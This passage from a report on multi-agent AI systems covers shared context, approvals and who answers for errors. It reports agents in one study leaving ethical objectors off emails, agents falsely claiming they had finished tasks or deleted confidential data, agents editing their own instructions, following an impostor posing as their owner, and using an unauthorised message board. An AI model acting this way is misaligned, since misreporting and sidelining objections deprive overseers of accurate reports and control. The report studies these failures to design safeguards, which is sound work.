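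Formal authority still carries some power. Aghion and Tirole describe an uninformed supervisor who would rather do nothing than risk a harmful project. She can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules the harmful project out. The manager could likewise refuse to sign until A submits both suppliers' complete delivery records, which works for dangers she knows to ask about.

### Objectors who drop off the mailing list

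*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result among agents that worked together. It compares single agents with "AI organizations", in which several agents with different roles communicate and pursue a common goal. Both received the same 12 tasks, each of which set a business goal against an ethical concern.

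In ten tasks, which drew on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Its managers, specialists and interns were agents that emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent had to simulate a discussion among the same roles before writing. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers built software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

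A panel of models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics, which Shen and colleagues define as adherence to principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business value, but the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received very high ethics scores. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also gave the single agents higher ethics scores, 0.72 compared with 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

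In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentioned that low-income and minority customers paid the most in fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. An organisation of agents proposed focusing on postcodes with low household incomes and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

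The transcripts suggest how the concerns got lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical objections by email, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored these emails and then left the objectors out of later ones. The agents with narrow jobs had no right to overrule an objection, but by choosing who received their emails, they made the objections less likely to influence the final proposal.

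The software teams lost track of their goal in another way. In one run of the news task, one agent documented the aim of minimising misinformation while another wrote ranking code that moved misinformation to the top, and neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. Reviewers helped little because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without comparing it with their own.

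Shen and colleagues did not restore the missing emails to see whether the proposals improved, so the transcripts show that routing removed objections but not how much of the gap it caused. The choice of model made a large difference as well. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' lead on ethics changed as follows:

| Task | Lead with Claude Opus 4.1 | Lead with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
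| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings, which supports the objection that training can limit the influence of context. In the third, the news task, its single agents and teams were both more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was about as large as Opus 4.1's. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

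Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none. For Opus 4.1, the gap did not depend strongly on the consultancy's structure, which mattered less than its model. Changing the organisation chart is therefore unlikely to be enough if agents can still leave each other off their emails.

### A plan or finished work

Control over context also affects how well a group works. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising agents in more than 25,000 runs, with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the four main arrangements, agents saw different things before they acted. The scores come from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents, in which a judge model rated the quality of their solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1:

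| Arrangement | What an agent sees before it acts | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: agents work in a fixed order and choose their own roles | The finished work of all the agents before it | 0.724 |
| Coordinator: one agent assigns roles to the others, which work in parallel | The coordinator's assignment | 0.640 |
| Broadcast: agents announce their intentions and then decide | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
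| Shared: all agents decide at once | The roles that agents had in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The sequential arrangement did 44% better than having all agents decide at once. In a larger test with 16 agents on multi-phase tasks, it also beat the coordinator with all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 in the sequential arrangement and 0.767 with the coordinator, a gain of 14%. DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 each gained about 12%.

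Dochkina attributes the advantage to the kind of information agents receive. Finished work is a fact about the current task, while intentions can change and old roles may not suit the new task. A coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement, and the other agents have little other information. In this report's terms, the coordinator curates every agent's context, and the groups did better without a coordinator.

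However, the arrangements differ in more than what agents can see. Agents in the sequential one also take turns and choose their roles, and Dochkina did not separate these effects. The tasks were synthetic, and only models graded the results. Working in turn also takes longer, since each agent must wait for the previous one.

Weaker models seem to need more direction. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher when agents chose their own roles than when their roles were fixed (0.594 against 0.574), but GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that self-organisation requires a capable model. However, GLM-5 was among the models that did better when agents worked in sequence than under a coordinator, so even a weaker model can benefit from seeing finished work.

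The sequential arrangement shifts control over context to whoever sets the order, because that person or agent decides whose work the others read first. If A always contributes before B and C, then B and C both start from A's view of the suppliers.

Agents sometimes become coordinators without being appointed. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation used an unauthorised shared message board, and one of them came to direct much of the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

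### Giving the decider other sources

The most direct remedy is to raise E by giving the manager access to the record and an easy way to check it. The harness could attach a list of everything A found, marking the items A put in the note. She would then see that A had left out six of ten facts. If the note contains three facts for Y and one for X, and five of the six omitted facts favour X, then an omitted fact she opens at random has a five in six chance of favouring X. One such fact would not show that the note is slanted, since most of the ten facts favour X anyway. But if she opens three and all of them favour X, she has good reason to read the rest. The harness should compile the list because A could leave items out of its own list as easily as out of its note.

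In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a system for developing economic theories. Its agents never message each other directly. Each writes its results to a shared file that the other agents and the researcher can read, so no agent can quietly choose which others see its work. Further agents check the work for particular kinds of error. They can report a problem and recommend going back a step, but they cannot certify that a result is correct or force a revision. Zhu and colleagues reason that these checkers are also language models, so their certification could make an error look verified. The researcher makes the decisions, especially those that would be hard to reverse.

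Two evaluators compared the new system's papers on five topics with papers from an ordinary session, without knowing which was which. Both preferred the new system's papers on the same four topics, and the average severity of errors fell from 1.58 to 1.16. On the fifth topic, the system had oversimplified an important economic mechanism. The test covered few topics, and the system differs from an ordinary session in many ways, so the results don't show how much the shared files contributed.

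The manager could also ask for a second summary from an agent that has read the record but not A's note. In the ten-fact example, a second note with four randomly chosen facts would favour X or favour neither option in 185 of the 210 possible selections. If A had written its note to favour Y, the two notes would therefore give different results 88% of the time, and the manager would know to look further.

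That figure assumes that the second agent selects independently of A. Two instances of the same model with similar instructions may well leave out the same things. A second agent also adds little if it only approves what it receives, as the reviewers did in Shen and colleagues' software teams. Whoever chooses the second agent and decides what it may read gains part of the power that A has lost.

Asking for one note in favour of each supplier can also mislead the manager, although it seems fairer, because limited space can make a lopsided case look close. If each advocate has room for only four facts, the manager sees a tie of four to four, even though the facts stand six to four for X. The manager sees the true balance only if each note has room for six facts.

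### Evidence and permission

These remedies help the manager decide, while a further safeguard limits what the other agents may do because of something they have read. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a text can inform an agent's decision without giving the agent any authority. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to the contact person at a partner company, and a trusted directory identifies that person as Alice. The agent also retrieves a document containing an instruction to send a copy to Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only identifies the recipient the user has already permitted, while sending a copy to Bob would require new permission from someone with authority over the report.

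An agent has to know whether a source has the right to give an approval, even when the form of the answer is restricted. If an agent asks whether a draft is approved for release and the source can reply only "yes" or "no", a "yes" may still lead the agent to send confidential data outside the company.

Summaries blur this distinction. A summary may combine facts with an approval, so that a later agent can't tell who approved what. As a remedy, Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence. For the supplier contract, this could look as follows:

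| What agent B reads | What B may do with it | What still needs the manager |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email asking B to confirm a $3,000 set-up fee | Learn the amount of the fee | Agreeing to the fee |
| A's note recommending Y | Prepare questions for Y | Choosing Y |
| A summary stating that the manager has approved "the price and fees" | Look up the original approval | Any fee the original does not cover |
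| The manager's approval of $38,000 a year in the approvals log | Confirm that price | Any other term |

B should not be the only one to apply these rules, because B is a model and the texts it reads may sway it. The software that sends offers and payments can also check each action against the approvals log, provided the log records the full terms of each approval. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system then issues a general credential for sending mail, which the mail service correctly accepts for a message to Bob. Similarly, a log entry that reads only "supplier payments approved" would let C pay the set-up fee.

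These checks stop an agent from treating A's recommendation as an approval, but they don't show whether the manager based a real approval on a selective note, so the approvals log could also store the version of the note she read and the list of what A left out. If she learns the omitted facts about X before the contract starts, she can see that they were missing when she approved Y and reopen the choice.

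## Who answers for a decision after several handovers

The approvals log would show that nobody approved the supplier's $3,000 set-up fee, but the firm may look at it only after the money has gone. Suppose the payment happens like this:

1. A session of agent B writes in its summary that the manager has approved "the price and fees". She approved only the price, and the summary also omits her spending limit.
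2. B's next session reads the summary and tells the supplier that the firm accepts the fee.
3. Agent C reads the same summary and adds the fee to Friday's payments.
4. The manager releases all thirty of Friday's payments together, ten minutes before the bank's deadline.

The fee takes first-year spending over her limit, and the accounts department wants to know who answers for it.

### Four questions about one payment

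Someone *causes* the payment if it would not have happened without them. Someone is *responsible* for it if they had a duty to prevent it and enough knowledge and control to do so. Someone can *explain* it if they can show, with evidence, why it happened. Someone is *liable* for it if the law makes them bear the loss.

| | Caused it | Responsible for it | Can explain it | Liable for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
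| B's and C's sessions | Yes | No | Only through the record, because they have ended | No |
| Manager | Yes, by releasing it | Partly | She knows what she saw, but not how the fee got onto the list | Rarely to outsiders |
| Engineer who set up the summaries | Yes, by letting an approval travel without its source | Yes, if the danger was foreseeable | Yes, with the record | Rarely to outsiders |
| The firm | Yes, through its staff and agents | Yes | Only if it kept the record | It bears the loss unless the supplier returns the money |

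The agents are not responsible in this sense because nobody can yet hold them to a duty. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "responsibility" only for people and institutions. In that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines.

In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the system's state showed it had not. One reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. If the accounts department asks C why it paid the fee, C's answer is therefore weak evidence. The agents in the study could also edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions and memory, so a log meant as evidence has to be stored where the agents can't change it.

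### Many hands and one signature

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top can mean blaming someone who could not have known what was happening, while blaming the whole group gives no individual a reason to act differently. Thompson preferred to judge each person by their own contribution and to examine excuses such as ignorance one by one.

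Everyone involved in the payment has such an excuse. The manager relied on a list that looked routine. The engineer didn't write the summary, and the accounts department didn't see the fee until it had left the bank. The agents made the two most direct mistakes but cannot answer for them. Even if the firm judges each person fairly, their shares of the blame may add up to much less than the whole mistake. The firm can prevent this by naming, in advance, a person who answers for each agent's work.

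But naming a person can also put the blame on someone who had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), studied accidents with automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

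The manager is in this position because hers is the only human name on the payment. She had ten minutes to check thirty payments, or 20 seconds each, and the list did not show where the approval of the fee came from. But she had set the limit herself, and a line reading "set-up fee, $3,000" might have reminded her of it. She carries some responsibility for releasing the payments without asking. Whoever set her that task carries more, because even a careful person could not have done it properly in the time allowed.

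### How an instruction loses its author

To work any of this out, the firm needs to know where "the price and fees" came from. Suppose each handover keeps an instruction's origin with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and that nobody can restore an origin once it is lost. The probability that the origin survives n handovers is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 77% after five handovers, 60% after ten and just under 50% after fourteen. For the origin to have a 95% chance of surviving ten handovers, each one would have to keep it 99.5% of the time. A model that rewrites its notes is unlikely to be that reliable, but software that copies the author and date along with each instruction could be.

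A link to the source is still not enough, because B's summary could have linked correctly to the manager's message and misreported what she wrote. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) give a similar example in *BLADE*. A program correctly finds that the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer, even though that answer traces back to a correct result.

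BLADE therefore has a model examine selected handovers and judge whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. On four sets of failed runs, information about the dependencies between steps changed the share of correctly located errors by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points. Checking how agents had used their sources added another 2.4 to 3.4 points in every set. Checking every handover was often no better than checking only the 13% to 23% that seemed most relevant.

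### Finding the agent and the step

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying which agent caused a run to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this line of research with Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The step is harder to identify because an agent usually acts several times, so a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

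In Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. By this rule, the decisive error in the payment is B's summary.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. If an agent is supposed to catch an earlier mistake and misses it, the failure belongs to that agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. If C had to check every approval against the log, C's step would be decisive. Applied to people, the rule would put the blame on the manager, who had the last chance to stop the payment. The rule helps engineers find which check to repair, but using it to assign blame could create a moral crumple zone.

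Chen and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on what the log contains. Their records of 220 failures include everything each agent received and produced. With these full records, their standard method found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. In the payment case, a log of outputs would show that C paid the fee, but not that C had read a false statement about the approval.

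In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures so far. They trained a small, fast program on failures with known causes and tested it partly on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. The table compares such inserted errors with errors that agents made by themselves.

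| Test | Errors | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result in 2025 | Agents' own | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full log | Agents' own | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full log and reruns | Agents' own | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, hand-built system | Agents' own | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, automatically built teams | Agents' own | 66.7% | 54.0% |
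| Guo and colleagues, one system from Who&When Pro | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues' failures | Agents' own | – | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues, Who&When Pro | Inserted | – | 90.9% |

The tests differ in difficulty and in what the methods received. Chen and colleagues' figures are for methods that were given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, using the full log gave 59.1% and 26.1%. But the gap between inserted and natural errors is much larger than such differences. Inserted errors may be easier to find because the insertion leaves traces. Guo and colleagues noticed that in one system's runs in Who&When Pro, the orchestrator's ledger revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 cases, and they removed the ledger before testing.

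RecordRoute also did much worse on agent frameworks that it had not seen in training. When Duan and colleagues tested it on these, it located 49.0% of the errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have located.

Some failures have no single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web before writing code, while another would accept code straight away. The paper concludes that models are better at attribution than earlier tests suggest, since models asked several times find many of the attributions that experts consider reasonable. A list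 of reasonable attributions helps an engineer who can repair several weak points, but it is less help to a firm that has to decide whose budget the $3,000 comes out of. The firm would have fewer such disputes if it wrote down who must check what before the work began.

These tools are still useful to an investigator for narrowing down where to start reading. On another set of 126 natural failures, averaging about nine steps each, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37.5% of the time, but the faulty step was among its first three choices 77.8% of the time. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 of their failures cost about $1.90.

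*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents in production, reruns a failed case where possible, changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. If this doesn't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", so that the system won't train the model to work around a broken tool. Similarly, the firm could rerun C with only the summary corrected. If C then leaves the fee unpaid, the summary was a cause, but that wouldn't show who should have checked it.

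### When someone poses as the owner

All these methods assume that the log correctly shows who gave each instruction. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues tested this assumption by posing as an agent's owner. The attempt failed in a channel where the agent already knew its owner, but in a new channel the agent accepted the impostor and followed instructions. The researchers warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority.

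If someone used the manager's name in a new chat to ask C for a payment, the log might record the request as hers. She would then have to prove that she never made it. If C's session ended soon afterwards, the notes for the next session would attribute the request to the manager without mentioning that it came through an unfamiliar chat.

### Reputation without a stable self

One proposed remedy is to give agents a public track record. Ratings help customers avoid bad sellers and give sellers a reason to behave well. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this can't work for language model agents. Their argument runs as follows:

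1. A reputation is useful only if it belongs to something that behaves consistently over time, responds to sanctions and is costly to replace.
2. An agent is a collection of parts, including a model, instructions, tool permissions and memory. Changing any of them may change its behaviour, and an attacker can change its persona.
3. The agent may also be unaffected by a bad rating.
4. A good rating therefore doesn't predict what the agent will do next, and a bad one doesn't correct it.

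They recommend constraining agents in advance through protocols that make their actions observable and limit what they can do.

The second step is well supported, since changing the instructions alone was enough to make the assistant Paul lose its persona. The third matters less if a person or a company earns money from the agent. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this case. An agent, or whoever controls it, can work honestly and keep earning, or cheat once, abandon its identity and start again under a new one. Cheating does not pay if

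one-off gain < income lost while rebuilding the reputation + cost of a new identity + forfeited deposit.

Suppose an agent's reputation brings its operator $500 a month, and the operator could run off with $4,000 of a client's money. If rebuilding the reputation takes twelve months, cheating costs $6,000 in lost income and doesn't pay. If it takes three months, cheating costs only $1,500. A deposit of $3,000 that the operator forfeits for misconduct would raise this to $4,500, which is enough again. (These figures ignore the cost of a new identity and the fact that later income is worth less than present income.)

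Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because clients entrust more money to a well-rated agent. A deposit also makes honest work more expensive and may lead the agent to put less effort into it.

New identities are easy to create in some existing markets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined registries on three blockchains that follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the identity and reputation of agents. Most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent, and fake identities were widely used to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains.

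*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem with Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, so if an operator secretly changes an agent's model, the old model's good ratings soon count for little. A single rating also has limited influence. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5, and the worst possible first rating lowers it only to 0.458.

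In simulations, the scores were accurate only while most raters were honest. Once dishonest raters approached half of the total, the service wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. When requests went to agents at random, the service identified almost all the liars, with an accuracy of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. When agents refused to use any with low scores, accuracy fell to 0.07 because nobody collected further evidence. The firm would make the same mistake if it never ordered from supplier X again.

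Reputation can therefore work when it belongs to an operator who has something to lose. In the set-up fee case, though, the supplier has no reason to give B a bad rating, because B's mistake earned the supplier $3,000.

### Signed delegation

A credential answers a narrower question, namely who authorised an agent to do something. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a framework with four layers:

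| Layer | What it contains | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic fingerprint | A hash of the model and information about its origin | Which model the agent is supposed to run |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Measurements of how the agent performs over time | Whether someone has swapped the model |
| Cryptographic identity | A key with which the agent signs its actions | Which agent acted |
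| Delegation | A permission signed by a person, with a scope and an expiry date | Who answers for the action |

The manager could sign a permission for C to pay this supplier up to $38,000 until the end of the year. C would sign each payment and attach the permission, and the bank would check both signatures, the amount and the date. An impostor in a new chat could not produce the manager's signature. The manager could not deny having given the permission unless somebody had stolen her key.

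But this permission would not have stopped the $3,000 set-up fee, because C had paid only the $5,000 deposit and the total would still have been well within the limit. To stop the fee, the permission would have to list the invoices or kinds of charge that C may pay, and the bank would need a way to tell them apart. A signature also doesn't show that the signer understood what she signed. If the manager signs thirty permissions in ten minutes, the firm has better evidence of who approved the fee, but she hasn't reviewed it any more carefully.

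The fingerprints are less convincing. A firm that uses a model hosted by another company can't compute a hash of it and has to take the provider's word. Ramil and colleagues leave out hardware that could prove which model is running, so they rely on behaviour to reveal a swapped model. But an agent's behaviour can change a great deal when only its context changes, which could trigger false alarms. Their mathematical proofs of several security properties hold only under the framework's assumptions.

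Credentials help outsiders such as banks and suppliers only if they all accept the same ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues note that its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. Until there is a common standard, the firm can use signed permissions inside its own systems, where it controls both the agents and the software that checks the permissions.

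### A company run by agents

Credentials link an agent to a person, but that person may have no money or may have had no realistic way to control the agent. For such cases, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to be identifiable people. They would give a managing agent the digital certificate that makes the company's actions valid, and that agent could pass narrower permissions to other agents.

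Thin identity follows directly, because each certificate leads to the A-corp and from there to its owners. Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity would develop over time:

1. Agents need resources such as money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and in this system they would hold them through A-corps.
2. An agent that manages an A-corp would therefore share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste or steal its resources.
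3. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.
4. The remaining A-corps would each pursue a fairly coherent set of goals, and would avoid breaking the law because damages would cost them resources.

A drawback of the third step is that other people would bear the losses caused by A-corps that fail. An A-corp with little money could not pay much in damages, and its owners might be responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. People might therefore set up A-corps to avoid liability for risky work. Requiring a deposit or insurance would reduce this danger, but would make honest A-corps more expensive to run, as deposits do for rated agents.

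Arbel and colleagues respond to several other objections, including that agents might behave well only until they are powerful enough not to, and that companies run by AI could gradually take economic power from people. They also think few would adopt the new form voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

An A-corp would be more trouble than it is worth for the set-up fee, because the firm already exists, has money and can be sued. If an A-corp had made the payment on the firm's behalf, the firm could claim the $3,000 from it, but the certificate would show only that the A-corp had acted. Anyone would still need the record to find out that one session had misreported an approval to another.

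### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act puts duties on people and companies and gives agents no legal status. Its rules on logs and oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and education. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

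Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, override a result and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor with 20 seconds per decision would be unlikely to meet that description, so the rule offers some protection against moral crumple zones.

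These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed high-risk areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

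Ordinary purchasing is not among the listed areas, so the firm's three agents would probably not be covered. The same software would be covered if the firm used it to rank job applicants. Even where the duties apply, Article 12 does not explicitly require a log of everything the model received, which Chen and colleagues found very useful for locating errors. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If an auditor notices the set-up fee ten months after the payment, a firm that kept its logs for only six months will still have a record that the manager released the payment, but no evidence that B's summary misreported what she had approved.

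## What changes in organisations of people and agents

Many safeguards for shared context need a person with time to use them, such as a manager who compares a summary with the record or a reviewer who approves new entries. But some companies are cutting managers, partly because they expect AI to take over passing information between people. The results will depend on what else those managers did.

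### Hierarchy as information routing

The best-known case for doing without middle managers comes from Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay from spring 2026. (Jack Dorsey heads the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha advises the investment firm Sequoia.) They argue as follows:

1. A leader can manage only about three to eight people effectively.
2. Large organisations therefore need layers of managers, whose main job is to collect information from below and pass decisions down.
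3. Every extra layer slows the information down.
4. If a company's work leaves digital records, AI can maintain a current picture of the whole business and give each person the part they need.
5. Such a company no longer needs a permanent layer of middle managers.

Dorsey and Botha's first example of hierarchy is the Roman army, which had commanders for units of 8, 80, 480 and about 5,000 soldiers. They also list recent companies that tried to loosen the hierarchy. Spotify moved back towards conventional management as it grew, Zappos lost many employees, and Valve's flat structure proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha think these attempts lacked a technology that could handle the coordination.

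The number of managers depends heavily on how many people each can supervise. A company with 4,096 workers and eight people per manager needs 512 + 64 + 8 + 1 = 585 managers in four layers. If software let each manager supervise 16 people, the company would need only 273 managers in three layers.

Block's employees work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, plans and code are already recorded. The company wants to use these records to build what Dorsey and Botha call a company world model, which would show what people are building, what is holding them up and where the resources are. Specialists would use it to make decisions about their own work. "Directly responsible individuals" would each take on one problem, such as why a certain group of merchants is leaving, perhaps for 90 days. "Player-coaches" would do technical work and also help colleagues develop.

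Liu's experiments with chains of notes support part of this argument. A report that passes through four layers of managers is a summary of summaries, and in the experiments, models lost much less information when the one writing a summary could read the full record. But a single world model of the company also spreads mistakes further, because an error in it may reach everyone, whereas a misinformed manager misleads one department.

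The second premise is the weakest because managers do more than route information. Dorsey and Botha's plan gives some of this other work to new roles. The responsible individuals can take people from other teams, the player-coaches develop staff, and people still make ethical and high-stakes decisions. If two responsible individuals want the same three engineers, the world model can show what the engineers are doing now, but someone has to decide who gets them, and Dorsey and Botha do not explain who. They say Block is in the early stages and expect parts of the plan to break, and the essay reports no results.

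### Power for whoever configures the agents

The opposing view is that removing intermediaries moves their power to the people who configure the agents and their shared context. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, bases a version of this on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished the right to give a command from the probability that others will obey it:

1. In any organisation, the people with the formal right to decide differ to some extent from those who actually get their way.
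2. Employees have ambitions of their own, but an agent pursues whatever objective someone has configured.
3. An agent is therefore a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it uses to check its own authority.
4. Introducing agents moves the gap between formal and actual power to their configuration, which few organisations examine.

If an engineer sets agent C to pay any invoice under $5,000 without asking for approval, the engineer is in effect deciding hundreds of payments, despite having no authority over spending in the organisation chart.

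Shariff wants companies to measure such gaps. For each right to decide, the framework specifies who may do what, to which object, in what context and on whose authority. It also includes a score, the "DNA-Coefficient", for how far practice differs from the documents. A simple version would count cases in a log. For example, if company policy requires the manager to approve every fee, but she approved only 10 of the last 40 and C paid the other 30 under the engineer's setting, the policy held in 25% of cases. Shariff's full method would also use interviews and an analysis of who consults whom. Shariff acknowledges that nobody has tested these measures yet.

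The experiments described earlier broadly support the argument, but they do not show that agents do only what they are configured to do. Small changes to an agent's notes or instructions changed its behaviour, yet the agents in Shen and colleagues' consultancy also left objectors out of emails without being told to. The people who configure agents have a great deal of influence, though they may not foresee what their settings will do.

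Shariff also uses only part of Weber's account. *Two types of bureaucracy* (1996) points out that Weber identified two sources of authority in bureaucracies, holding an office and having knowledge. The engineer controls what C may pay but knows little about suppliers. Whoever writes the notes about suppliers has the power that comes from knowledge, so the power that managers lose would be divided between those who set permissions and those who supply facts.

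Shariff recommends that a board committee, internal auditors or an outside firm oversee how agents are set up, so that the technology department doesn't supervise itself. Before anyone used a score, someone from the business would also have to confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer that the logs are complete, and a compliance officer that the planned use is proportionate. In a small firm, one person may do all three jobs, and the check would then add little. Shariff admits to a professional interest in the kind of executive post whose discretion these safeguards would limit.

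### Knowledge that stays out of the record

Both arguments concern information that has reached the system, whereas the sociologist Michel Crozier studied people who had reasons to withhold what they knew. His fieldwork in French organisations included several factories of the state tobacco monopoly, according to *Michel Crozier's Long March*. In the usual account of those factories, rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and they kept any drawings and written instructions from everyone else. Production workers and supervisors depended on them, although they had no formal authority over either group.

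In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier treats the members of an organisation as independent actors with their own strategies. He describes a "vicious circle" in which people resist impersonal rules and the organisation responds with more rules and closer control.

The same could happen with shared memory. Suppose a purchasing officer notices that one supplier's sales director makes concessions in the last week of each quarter. If she records this, agent B can use it, and she becomes easier to replace. If she keeps it to herself, B negotiates less well, and the firm may then demand that staff record more, which gives her another reason to hold back. Dorsey and Botha assume that the record already contains what managers know, but people choose what to write down and may record less once they expect the record to replace them.

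The purchasing officer has less control over her knowledge than the maintenance workers had over theirs. If she negotiates by email, an agent with access to the messages may discover the pattern without her help. The agent has no access to what she hears over lunch, so AI may make unrecorded conversations more valuable.

### Up or down the hierarchy

Earlier computer systems also changed who decided what, though not all in the same direction. *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives two examples. Better access to medical information lets nurses handle cases that once needed a doctor. Ambassadors used to make major decisions alone because consulting their governments took so long, but fast communication now lets their governments decide.

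In the theory behind this, a hierarchy limits how much each worker has to learn. Workers learn to solve common problems and ask a manager about rare ones, because both learning and the manager's time cost money.

For a simple version, let a be the cost of teaching a worker to solve every kind of problem, and let c be the cost of the manager's time if the worker asked about every case. The worker leaves a fraction u of the kinds of problem unlearned, starting with the rarest. Because these are rare, assume they make up only u² of actual cases. The total cost is then

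a(1 − u) + cu².

This is lowest when u = a/(2c), as long as a is no greater than 2c. The worker therefore passes a fraction (a/(2c))² of cases to the manager.

| | Cost of learning (a) | Cost of asking (c) | Cases passed to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 16% |
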